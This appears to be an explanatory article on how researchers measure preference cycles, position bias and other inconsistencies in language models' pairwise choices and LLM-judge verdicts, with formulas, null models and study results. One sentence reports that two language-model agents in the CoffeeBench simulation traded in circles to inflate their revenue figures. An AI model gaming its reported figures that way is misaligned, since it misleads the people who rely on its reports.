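# Measuring and reducing inconsistent preferences in large language models with interpretability methods

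## What does it mean for a language model's preferences to be inconsistent?

A language model choosing between two options at a time may pick A over B, B over C, and then C over A, which researchers call a preference cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave the model dilemmas from the Moral Machine, in which a runaway car must hit one person or another, and asked which person should be sacrificed. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman. To be consistent, it would also have to choose the athlete over the old woman, but it chose the old woman by a wide margin.

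In ordinary use, a "preference" is something in a person's mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) accordingly treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone. Language model researchers mostly use the word in Samuelson's sense, so a model prefers A to B if it regularly picks A over B. This doesn't imply that the model experiences or desires anything. Chawla and colleagues similarly caution that a model's behaviour can look as if a preference ordering produced it, whatever the mechanism really is.

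Researchers study such choices in two settings. In one, the model chooses between tasks, outcomes or moral cases, as above. In the other, it serves as an LLM judge, comparing two pieces of text so that a developer can use its verdict to rank systems or filter data. The same mathematics applies to both, but a cycle in moral choices is not evidence of a cycle in verdicts about summaries, or vice versa.

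### Why a cycle rules out a utility score

A ≻ B means that the chooser prefers A to B, and A ~ B means that the chooser is indifferent between them. Theories of choice usually start from two conditions on these relations. Completeness requires that A ≻ B, B ≻ A, or A ~ B holds for every pair of options. Transitivity requires that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.

Language models may not satisfy completeness. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose, especially in hard ethical cases, or say that they are picking at random. Experimenters therefore tend to force an answer, which records a preference even when the model would have said "neither". In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) also measure how much probability a model puts on the permitted answers.

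A utility function gives each option one number, so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. A cycle makes this impossible, because the three choices would require u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), and u(A) would then have to be larger than itself. If a finite set of choices is complete and transitive and has no ties, a utility function does exist, and one example is the number of options that each option beats. If A ≻ B, then A beats B and everything that B beats, so A has the higher score.

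When ties are allowed, preferences can fail to be transitive in a milder way, without forming a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last, so indifference is not transitive. Forced-choice experiments do not allow ties, so if A ≻ B and B ≻ C but not A ≻ C, then C ≻ A. In these experiments, every failure of transitivity among three options is therefore a cycle.

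Sensible comparisons can produce cyclic preferences. Another of the encyclopedia's examples has three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. In each comparison, the other two colours tie. Someone who always prefers the box with the nicer ball will therefore prefer box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1.

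### What a cycle costs

Suppose a developer wants to rank three chatbots, X, Y and Z. To save money, the developer picks one as a baseline and has an LLM judge compare only the other two with it. The judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. With Y as the baseline, X wins and Z loses, so the ranking is X, Y, Z. With Z as the baseline, the ranking is Y, Z, X, and with X it is Z, X, Y. The choice of baseline determines which chatbot comes first, even though the judge's preferences stay the same. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that rankings by real judges do shift with the baseline.

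The older and more famous problem with inconsistent preferences is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can offer her C for A plus 10 cents, then B for C plus 10 cents, then A for B plus 10 cents. She ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

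The pump works only if the collector can trade stamps against money and a preferred swap is always worth some sum to her, however much she has already paid. Her preferences must also stay the same while she trades, and she must consider each offer on its own, without looking ahead. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, analyzes a version in which she does look ahead and only the last swap costs money. Because she knows all three offers, she can predict that if she accepts B at the second step, she will pay to swap it for A and end up with A minus the fee. She prefers the C she already holds, so she refuses the swap and the pump fails.

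Gustafsson repairs the money pump by moving the fee to the start. The dealer first proposes that she pay a small fee and keep her stamp, A. If she declines, he will offer B for A, and if she declines that too, C for A. She would accept the last offer because she prefers C to A. At the second step she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Declining the first proposal thus means ending with B, and she prefers A minus the fee to B, so she pays, even though she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. Philosophers have disputed both that cycles expose a chooser to exploitation and that exploitation would prove the chooser irrational, as Mongin noted in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012).

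A language model answering questions resembles the collector only loosely. It has no stamps or money, and each new conversation starts without any record of earlier ones unless someone supplies it. Experimenters often want this separation. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) had Llama models choose between gambles and ran every trial separately so that no choice could influence another. A cycle in this kind of data means that the answers to three separate prompts are inconsistent with one another, even though no trades took place.

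The argument regains some force when a model acts for somebody. Buchanan and Foster point out that a counterparty could then use the cycle to take money repeatedly from the person who delegated the decision. Some agents do carry holdings from one decision to the next. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated economy run by language models, the coffee roasters keep cash and stock over 30 simulated days. Two of the roasters traded in circles, but they did so to inflate their revenue figures, which is unrelated to preference cycles. How much a counterparty could extract from such an agent would depend on how reliably the agent repeats its cyclic choices and whether it detects from its records that it has bought the same thing before.

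### Inconsistencies that are not cycles

A cycle needs three options, but a model can also contradict itself about a single pair. In the simplest case, its choice changes with the order of the options. For example, it might pick whichever of the athlete and the executive appears first in the prompt. Researchers call this position bias.

Position bias is different from intransitivity, but it can affect whether a model's preferences look transitive. Suppose a judge always picks the first option. If it sees A and B, then B and C, then A and C, it prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. These choices are perfectly transitive, but they depend only on the order of the options. If the last pair is shown as C and A instead, the same habit produces a cycle. Real models can also be fairly transitive while remaining sensitive to order. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential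 Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) had models compare the answer options of exam questions. GPT-4o made the same choice under both orders for only 67% of pairs, yet it scored 89% on transitivity when the order stayed fixed, against 59% for random answers. Position bias also appears in more recent models, and it can work against the first option. In a small check with three products at a time, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that listing a product first reduced the chance that GPT-5 would pick it by about 31 percentage points.

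Negating the question is another way to test a single pair. If the old woman is the answer to "who should be sacrificed?", the athlete should be the answer to "who should be spared?". *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models for this, as well as for transitivity and the effect of option order. When Llama-3-8B compared summaries for coherence, it correctly reversed its answer to the negated question 49% of the time, which is about chance. On the same task, its preferences contained no cycle in 91% of the sampled sets of five summaries. Zhao and colleagues asked models to rank four options from best to worst and then from worst to best. GPT-4o did best of the models they tested, but its two rankings were exact reverses of each other less than half the time.

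The last kind of failure occurs when the available options change. Adding a third option that is neither the best nor a serious rival should not change the odds between the first two, a condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. People violate this condition in the attraction effect, one of the cases that *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) sets out to explain. Most people choose y over x, but most choose x once a decoy is added that is worse than x in every respect but not worse than y in every respect.

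*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a large test of the condition on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed option and writes no text. The test compared the odds between the right label for a text and its strongest wrong rival, with and without an extra label. Every kind of extra label changed the odds. Even when the extra label was a news topic added to a question about banking and received at most 0.1% of the probability, the typical shift was enough to turn an even split into roughly 55 to 45. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability away from that answer, so the attraction effect did not appear. Jev is a classifier and its labels have correct answers, so these results are stronger evidence about verdicts than about choices between outcomes, and only indirect evidence about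 chat models.

In practice, models can do well on some of these properties and worse on others. Buchanan and Foster had models choose between investment portfolios and found that their choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The models did worst at ignoring irrelevant alternatives and at treating identical portfolios alike under different labels. Each portfolio consisted of only an expected return and a standard deviation, which makes ranking easy, so models may be less transitive when the options are more complicated. Even so, removing cycles from a model's preferences might not make them consistent, because a model could pass every test of transitivity and still choose differently when the options are swapped.

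### Choice probabilities, graphs and scores

Ask a model the same question twenty times and it may answer A fourteen times and B six times. Its choice probability for A over B is then about 0.7. With access to the model's internal scores there is a shortcut. Before a model emits a token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the permitted answers are the letters A and B, the odds between them are

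P(A)/P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B)/τ),

where u_A and u_B are the two logits and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. One pass through the model is enough to read off the probability, with no sampling.

The scores within that one pass cannot form a cycle, because numbers are ordered. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model can violate transitivity only across prompts. The model computes separate logits for the prompts comparing A with B, B with C, and A with C, and its preferences are transitive only if one ordering fits all three.

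Researchers represent a model's preferences as a preference graph, with a node for each option and, for each pair, an arrow from the option the model is more likely to choose to the other. A cycle is a route along the arrows that returns to its starting point. If there are no cycles, the options can be ranked so that every arrow points from a higher option to a lower one. Three options have three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of arrows, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Five options have 1,024 patterns but only 120 rankings, so longer lists are less likely to be consistent by chance. If some pairs are missing, a graph can have a cycle of four options without a cycle of three, as Liu and colleagues illustrate. If every pair is present, any graph with a cycle has a cycle of three, so checking every set of three options is enough to find out whether the graph has a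 cycle.

The arrows throw information away, since 0.51 and 0.99 look the same. The Bradley–Terry model keeps it. The model gives each option i a score s_i and predicts

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

If A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, the predicted probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, because their scores differ by 1. The probability of choosing B over C is the same. A and C differ by 2, so the probability of choosing A over C is higher, about 0.88. Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The Thurstone model is similar but uses a bell curve instead of this formula. Both belong to a family of models in which every option has one fixed score and each choice adds independent random noise.

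The Bradley–Terry formula resembles the one for logits, and the two are identical in form when τ = 1 and there are two permitted answers. But while a logit is specific to an answer in one prompt, an option must keep the same Bradley–Terry score in every prompt where it appears. This is a strong assumption, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model does not test it. Suppose a language model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time, in equal numbers of trials. The fit still completes without an error, but the best-fitting scores are all equal and predict an even split for every pair, even though the language model strongly favored one option in each.

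### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model between question and answer. A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer uses them to compute an update, which it adds to them. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations. After the last layer, the model turns the activations at the final position into logits. Whatever makes the model choose the athlete over the executive must therefore pass through the activations before the model produces the logits. Researchers can read activations only in models they run themselves, so Buchanan and Foster had to rely on repeated samples for the hosted models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

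A probe is a small statistical model, often a weighted sum, that predicts something from activations. A researcher might record the activations at one layer while the model reads descriptions of several hundred outcomes, and fit a probe to predict each outcome's Bradley–Terry score. If the probe also predicts well on outcomes that weren't used to fit it, the layer contains information about the score. But the model may not use this information when it chooses. Perhaps the outcomes with high scores all mention people, and the probe only detects people.

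Testing whether the model uses what a probe detects requires changing the model's activations. Steering does this by adding a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations during a run. If adding the probe's direction while the model reads option B makes it choose B more often, the direction can affect the choice. But a large enough addition will change almost any output, and a direction that seems to represent "good option" may only raise the logit of the letter B. Swapping the two options and repeating the test is a simple check for the second problem. Even a clean result doesn't show that the model relies on this direction without steering.

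Ablation addresses that question by removing a component or a direction, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, and observing what changes. For example, the component might be an attention head, a part of a layer that carries information from one token to another. If removing the head eliminates position bias without changing the model's other behaviour, the bias depended on that head. If nothing changes, the conclusion is weaker, because other components may be compensating for the missing head. A change in all of the model's behaviour may only mean that the ablation broke the model.

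Patching uses two runs that differ in one respect, such as a judge reading the same two summaries in opposite orders. The researcher copies the activations at one layer and one token from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run now gives the first run's answer. If it does, the information at that spot is enough to flip the verdict between these two prompts. Repeating this over many spots can narrow an effect down to a few. The result may not hold for other prompts.

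A preference cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, is harder to study with interpretability methods than a single choice because the three comparisons happen in separate runs. Each run may look orderly on its own, so researchers have to find what differed between them to explain the cycle. An option's internal score may have changed depending on which option it was compared with, or the scores may have stayed the same while something went wrong in the comparison.

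## How is intransitivity measured, and what can distort the result?

To measure how often a model produces preference cycles, researchers usually choose a set of options, ask the model about pairs of them in both orders and in several wordings, turn the answers into choice probabilities, and compute a measure of intransitivity. Each step can be done in different ways, some of which create cycles or hide them.

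### Which questions to ask

The number of cycles depends on the options as well as on the model. Song and colleagues took the gambles for their Llama models from experiments on people, including a set that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. These run from a 7-in-24 chance of winning 5 dollars to an 11-in-24 chance of winning 4 dollars, and each step adds 1/24 to the chance and takes 25 cents off the prize. Someone who ignores small differences in the odds will choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but may choose the better odds when comparing the first and last, which completes a cycle. Options that differ clearly in quality produce fewer cycles. When Xu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, it produced about twice as many cycles among three chatbots of similar strength as among three of very different strength.

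Checking three options for a cycle requires all three comparisons between them, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 1,225 for 50 options to 19,900 for 200. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had models choose between numbers, baby names and names of fictional cities. Their main experiment arranged about 200 options in a loop and compared each one only with its two neighbours. This was enough to show that the models favour larger numbers. But no three options in the loop were all compared with one another, so to study consistency the researchers went back to an older dataset that contained every pair.

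Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of prompts, but position bias is often too large to ignore. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which a language model chose between two texts. In the median run, order alone decided 40% of the items. Showing each pair once, in a random order, avoids the extra prompts, but then the researcher can't tell position bias from noise. Checking whether a model leans towards the first option on average isn't enough either, because opposite biases on different questions can cancel out. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found no significant overall lean for the LLM judge GPT-4.1-mini, but significant position bias on 24 of 29 individual questions.

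Researchers who have results for both orders often average them, as Song and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did. If order shifts every comparison by a similar amount, averaging removes most of the shift, but it can also hide how unstable the choices are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse and analyzed the two orders separately. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed either the ranking of moral principles or the cycles that prevented a ranking.

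The order of the two statements matters most when the choice is close. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), researchers swapped the statements in 27,367 pairs given to Jev, the commercial classifier that returns probabilities. The swap changed the winner for 11% of the pairs where Jev had given its choice a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and for none of those where the probability was above 0.95.

Wording and labels can also distort the result. Chawla and colleagues wrote two phrasings of each question, used each with and without a role for the model to play (such as a professional comedian judging jokes), and replaced the labels A and B with random letters. Showing the options in both orders brings the total to eight prompts per pair, or 9,800 for all pairs of 50 options, before any repeats. Labels may matter less than order. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the letters on exam answers with Arabic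 or Roman numerals, the models' rankings stayed about 90% similar.

The simplest way to combine several wordings is to average their choice probabilities with equal weight, as in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). The average depends less on any one wording, but it may not describe the model's choices under any of them. Averaging can also produce a cycle when the model's choices are consistent within each wording but its ranking of the options differs between wordings. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis within each combination of wording and order.

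### Sampled answers, token probabilities and reasoning

Estimating choice probabilities from repeated answers works with any model, including those whose developers hide token probabilities, but the estimates are noisy. If the true probability is 0.5, an estimate from 10 answers has a standard error of about 0.16, and an estimate from 100 answers still has a standard error of 0.05.

Small samples also make it hard to tell strong preferences apart. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), GPT-6 Luna served as the judge and answered each prompt four times. All four answers agreed on 73% to 79% of the prompts, and the researchers recorded each unanimous result as odds of 9 to 1. With only four answers, a judge that picks one option with probability 0.9 would usually give the same results as one that picks it with probability 0.999.

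First-token probabilities avoid this problem. Wasson and colleagues labelled the two violations 1 and 2, asked for only a number, and read the probabilities of the two labels before the model generated anything. The method can't be used on models whose developers don't reveal these probabilities, such as Claude. The researchers could see probabilities for only the five most likely tokens for GPT-5.2 and the twenty most likely for Gemini. This was enough in their experiment, because the two labels together received at least 98% of the probability on average in every model.

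That share can be much lower if the first token isn't part of the answer. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) warns that it may belong to a preliminary comment. If a model is about to refuse with a sentence like "As an AI model I cannot", most of the probability falls on "As". Rescaling the remaining probabilities would then make a tiny difference between two unlikely answers look like a strong preference. To catch this, Buchanan and Foster propose a completeness index, the total probability of the permitted answers.

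Reasoning complicates both methods. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a first-token probability only measures how they would answer without it. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off in all the models they tested. Reading the probability after the reasoning doesn't help, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then. To estimate the choice probability, a researcher has to sample the reasoning many times and count the final answers, as Chawla and colleagues did for reasoning models.

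Testing whether reasoning makes choices more transitive requires prompts that differ only in whether they ask for reasoning. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses such a pair of prompts for choices between states of the world. Liu and colleagues found that asking for reasoning made verdicts less transitive in 29 of 30 combinations of model and task. They suggest that when the model reasons about each comparison, it may apply different standards in different comparisons. Sampled reasoning also adds randomness, which could produce cycles, and a single answer per pair cannot distinguish the two explanations. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning made pairwise verdicts more accurate but less transitive, so the effect doesn't seem to come from worse judgment.

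If people will use a model with reasoning switched on, sampled final answers are the best data because they show the behaviour users will get. First-token probabilities are more convenient for interpretability, because the model makes the whole choice in one forward pass and researchers can relate it to the activations in that pass.

### Ties and refusals

When a model refuses to choose, the experimenter can discard the answer, as Chawla and colleagues did with any output that didn't name one of the two options. This can make very different models look alike. Suppose one model refuses 95 times out of 100 and picks A in four of the remaining five answers. Another never refuses and picks A 80 times out of 100. Both have a measured choice probability of 0.8 for A, so researchers should report the share of discarded answers with the result.

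The alternative is to let the model declare a tie, but this requires a different definition of transitivity. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* uses the rule that if A beats B, and B beats or ties with C, then A must beat C. This rule is stricter than a ban on cycles. Suppose the drinker from the coffee example only notices differences of at least 500 grains of sugar. She prefers a cup without sugar to one with 600 grains, but can't tell either from a cup with 400. Her choices break the rule, although they contain no cycle. Rates of intransitivity from experiments that allow ties therefore can't be compared with cycle rates from forced choices.

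Ties can also come from counting, since a model that is indifferent between two options will split ten answers evenly about a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for building a preference graph treats a probability of exactly 1/2 as a preference for whichever option comes earlier in the list. If this happens often, it pushes the graph towards the order of the list, which is perfectly transitive. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

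### Four measures

The cycle rate is the share of three-option sets whose pairwise choices form a cycle. In one part of *JEV versus LLMs*, Jev compared all pairs among 80 responses. Of the 82,160 possible triples, 639 were cyclic, so the cycle rate was 0.8%. The paper also gives Kendall's coefficient of consistence, which is 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. With 80 options the maximum is 21,320, so the coefficient is 0.97. It is 0.03 below 1, even though only 0.8% of triples were cyclic, because at most about a quarter of triples can be cyclic.

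Liu and colleagues extend the idea to larger sets with s_tran(K), the share of K-option subsets whose preference graph contains no cycle of any length. If there are too many subsets to check, they sample up to 1,000. When every pair has an answer, s_tran(3) is 1 minus the cycle rate. Scores for different values of K are not comparable, because random answers leave 75% of triples free of cycles, but only 37.5% of four-option sets and 12% of five-option sets.

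The minimum feedback arc set measures how far the whole graph is from a ranking. When the options are ordered so that as few arrows as possible point from a lower option to a higher one, those backward arrows form the set, and the measure is their share of all arrows. This share can differ greatly from the cycle rate. If a model ranks 50 options perfectly except that it prefers the last to the first, each of the 48 options in between forms a cycle with those two, but only one of the 1,225 arrows is in the set. If the model had instead reversed two neighbours, there would be no cycles, because swapping them in the ranking would remove the backward arrow.

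Finding the order with the fewest backward arrows takes too long for large graphs, so Blumer and colleagues used an approximate algorithm, which can overstate that number but not understate it. They compared the result with 50 graphs that had the same pairs but random arrow directions. The lowest possible share of backward arrows is never more than half, since reversing an order turns all its backward arrows into forward ones. A share of one third is therefore two thirds of the upper limit.

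All three measures ignore how strong each preference is. Stochastic transitivity takes this into account, and it comes in a weak and a strong form. Write p_ij for the probability of choosing i over j, and suppose that p_ij and p_jk are both at least 1/2. Then

weak stochastic transitivity requires p_ik ≥ 1/2,

strong stochastic transitivity requires p_ik ≥ max(p_ij, p_jk).

If no probability is exactly 1/2, the weak form requires only that the arrows contain no cycle. The strong form requires i to beat k at least as reliably as i beats j and as j beats k. Chawla and colleagues note that the strong form holds in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models and in every other model of that family. A violation of the strong form is therefore evidence against these models even when there is no cycle.

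To measure the size of the violations, Chawla and colleagues first sort the options by their average choice probability against all the others. For every triple i, j, k in that order, they compute the deficit

max(max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0)

and then take the average. If A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with 0.8, and A beats C with only 0.6, the deficit is 0.2. The weak form still holds. If A beats C with probability 0.2, there is a cycle and the deficit is 0.6. The average is more informative than the share of triples with a violation, because 0.998 falling short of 0.999 also counts as a violation. Jev satisfied the weak form in 98% of triples and the strong form in 80%, which doesn't tell us how large the shortfalls were.

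Xu and colleagues had a similar worry about the cycle rate. If A always beats B and B always beats C, then a probability of 0.49 for A over C counts as a cycle just as 0 does. They instead use the Bradley–Terry formula to predict one of the three probabilities from the other two, and measure the gap between the predicted and observed values. This tests the formula as well as transitivity. Suppose a judge ranks A above B and B above C, and follows that order 90% of the time for every pair. It prefers A to C and B to C at the same odds, 9 to 1, so the formula predicts that it will pick A over B half the time. The judge actually picks A over B 90% of the time, so it appears inconsistent despite having a single order.

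### How many cycles noise produces

A model with perfectly consistent preferences can still produce cycles if its answers contain noise. Take the judge that ranks A above B above C and follows this order 90% of the time, independently for each pair. A cycle arises if it reverses only the comparison of A and C, or if it reverses both of the others. The probability is

0.9 · 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09.

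So with one answer per pair, the expected cycle rate is 9%. If the researcher instead asks about each pair nine times and takes the majority answer, the chance of getting a pair wrong falls from 10% to about 0.09%, and the cycle rate falls to about 0.1%. If every answer were a coin flip, the cycle rate would be 25%. The results for five options follow.

| How the answers arise | Cycle rate for three options | Sets of five without a cycle |
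|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 25% | 12% |
| One order, followed 90% of the time | 9% | 55% |
| One order, majority of nine answers per pair | 0.1% | 99.5% |

Beating the 25% cycle rate expected from coin flips therefore shows only that the choices have some structure. A model could have a rate far below 25% and still be less consistent than a single noisy preference order would predict. A cycle rate of 9% might mean that 9% of the triples are consistently cyclic, or that there are no stable cycles and the observed ones come from randomness in the answers.

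In practice, noise varies between pairs because close options are harder to separate. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the choice probabilities were 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88. With one answer per pair, a model that followed them would produce cycles in about 13% of triples. Repeated sampling lowers this rate too, but it takes more answers when the options are closer. If the model is exactly indifferent between all three options, the majority answer for each pair is random even after a thousand samples, and the cycle rate stays near 25%.

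Taking a majority vote only helps against independent errors. If a judge chooses a summary because it appears first, asking nine times in the same order will repeat the mistake.

Noise inflates the strong stochastic transitivity deficit as well. The judge that follows its order 90% of the time has a true deficit of zero, because all three probabilities equal 0.9. But a researcher who estimates each probability from ten answers will get slightly different values, and the larger of the first two will often exceed the third by chance. The expected deficit is about 0.07 with ten answers per pair, and still about 0.025 with 100.

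A measure therefore needs a null model, a simulation of the results expected if the language model had one consistent order plus noise. Chawla and colleagues first calculate each option's average choice probability, then fit a curve that predicts the probability for each pair from the difference between the two averages. The curve can have any shape, as long as it never falls as the difference grows and equals 1/2 when the difference is zero. Finally, they use the predicted probabilities to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of answers per pair as the real one, and compute the deficit in each. If the real deficit exceeds nearly all the simulated ones, sampling noise around a single order is an unlikely explanation. However, the average choice probability only approximates an option's underlying score, and a poor approximation could also affect the comparison.

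Song and colleagues use Bayes factors instead. For each set of gambles, they compare how well the answers fit two hypotheses, one requiring weak stochastic transitivity and the other allowing any choice probabilities. A Bayes factor above 3.16 counts as substantial evidence for transitivity, and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. Values in between are inconclusive, a category that a plain cycle rate lacks. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) provides another test of the same condition.

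First-token probabilities have no sampling noise to simulate, so Wasson and colleagues test for transitivity directly. A set of seven moral principles passes the easier test if the model's probabilities for all pairs agree with a single ranking. A stricter test requires the model to prefer the higher-ranked principle in every pair with a probability of at least 0.9. Random choices would pass the easier test only 0.24% of the time. But one cyclic triple out of 35 makes the whole set fail, so the test doesn't distinguish a model with a single near-tie from one with no ranking at all. A probability of 0.49 instead of 0.51 can also decide the result, and a small change in wording might reverse it.

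### When a bias looks like consistency

Distortions can also make a model look more transitive than it is. The judge that always picks the first option is an example. If a researcher numbers five summaries and shows it each pair once, with the lower number first, its choices form a perfect ranking, with a cycle rate of zero and an s_tran(5) of 100%. Repeating the comparisons a hundred times in the same order wouldn't change the result, and the strong stochastic transitivity deficit would also be zero.

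The algorithm that Liu and colleagues describe asks about each pair in this way, so such a judge would pass. Their results suggest that this happens in practice. When Mistral-7B compared summaries, 95% of the five-option sets had no cycle, the second-highest score of the ten models. But it made the same choice in both orders for only 60% of the pairs, when coin flips would give 50%. Liu and colleagues measured this separately, but Mistral-7B would look like one of the most consistent judges if they had reported only the cycle score.

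The result for the always-first judge depends on how the researcher orders the summaries in each pair. If the order is random for each pair, the judge's answers look like coin flips and the cycle rate rises to 25%. If the researcher asks in both orders and averages the answers, every choice probability is exactly 1/2, so there are no cycles, both forms of stochastic transitivity hold, and the judge looks indifferent between all the summaries. Averaging removes the false ranking, but the measured inconsistency is still zero. It would also be zero for a model that actually flips a coin each time, if the researcher knew the model's exact probabilities.

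Blumer and colleagues avoid this by drawing a separate arrow for each presentation order. A judge that always picks the first option then produces two opposite arrows for every pair. One of the two must point backwards, so the judge's feedback arc set contains half of all arrows, the worst possible score. But this measure mixes cycles with position bias. If a model changes its choice with the order for 20% of pairs, at least 10% of the arrows point backwards even without a cycle of three options. To separate the two problems, a researcher has to report how often choices stay the same when the order is swapped, alongside a measure of cycles. Reporting how far the choice probabilities are from 1/2 also helps.

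Neither measure shows whether the model answered the intended question. Blumer and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers it preferred, using 50 wordings. A third of the arrows pointed backwards when the wording was "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?", but only 0.2% did when it was "Regarding these two numbers, which one would you put first?" The model probably took the second question as a request to sort the numbers, which it can do almost perfectly without preferring any of them.

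## Do current language models have intransitive preferences?

Language models produce preference cycles, both in their own choices and when judging text, but how often depends heavily on the experiment. In one study, large models formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, while in another a weak judge came close to the 25% expected from coin flips.

### Choices between outcomes, gambles and names

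In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 18 open and 5 proprietary models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "You save a child from terminal illness". They required the model to answer A or B, presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and pooled the answers. They then checked how often the choices among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle. This rate fell steeply as models got better at MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and it was below 1% for the largest models. Larger models also chose the same outcome more reliably across repeats and orders.

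To turn the choices into scores, they fitted a Thurstone model in which each outcome has a mean utility μ and its own variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, which turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitted utilities predicted forced choices better for larger models. They also partly predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum to save from a fire. On these questions, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

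Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, and they use fitted utilities to calculate how a model would trade one outcome for another. They fit the utility of N lives in a given country as a·ln(N) + b, then find the numbers of lives at which two countries' utilities are equal. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. The logarithm makes such ratios hard to interpret. If a is the same for both countries, a ratio of 10 to 1 means that the utilities of the same number of lives in each country differ by a·ln(10), or about 2.3a. When a model's choices barely depend on the number of lives, a is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces a very large ratio.

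How researchers treat position bias affects the cycle rate. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between a car and 3,000 dollars, but it consistently chose the money at 10,000 dollars and the car at 1,000 dollars. Mazeika and colleagues infer that models express indifference by sticking to one letter, usually A for GPT-4o and B for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More broadly, they cite the fact that utility models fit much better after averaging over both orders. But averaging would improve the fit even if the habit were only a bias, because a utility model gives each outcome a score and can't represent a preference for the letter A.

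Averaging turns these pairs into even splits. If a set containing an even split can't count as a cycle, then indecision lowers the cycle rate. It's unclear how Mazeika and colleagues treated even splits or how many sets of three they sampled, because the appendix they cite for the sampling covers only robustness checks. It's also unclear how typical the pairs were. To avoid the expense of asking about all 124,750 pairs, the researchers started with a random batch and then favored pairs whose estimated utilities were close. Sets made up of such pairs should form cycles more often than sets drawn from the whole list.

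The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across seven languages, and also when the prompt had typing errors, different answer labels or long software logs before the question. This is good evidence that the average scores don't depend on one particular prompt, but weaker evidence that one score per outcome correctly describes a model's preferences. Chawla and colleagues later found that several orderings predict models' choices better than one.

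Gambles are a harder test than parrots and terminal illness because the options differ only slightly. Song and colleagues gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models five sets of five gambles. They wrote each question in six formats, for instance with the odds as a fraction or as a percentage, and collected 60,000 choices. Each of the 300 combinations of model, set and format had 20 answers for each pair of gambles. Only one combination gave substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity. The researchers also tested a second condition, which must hold if each answer follows a consistent ranking drawn at random, and found ten violations.

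Seven of these 11 violations came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and eight came from questions that gave the odds as percentages. Base models, which have not had the extra training that makes a model follow instructions or hold a conversation, had no violations. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training makes answers more variable.

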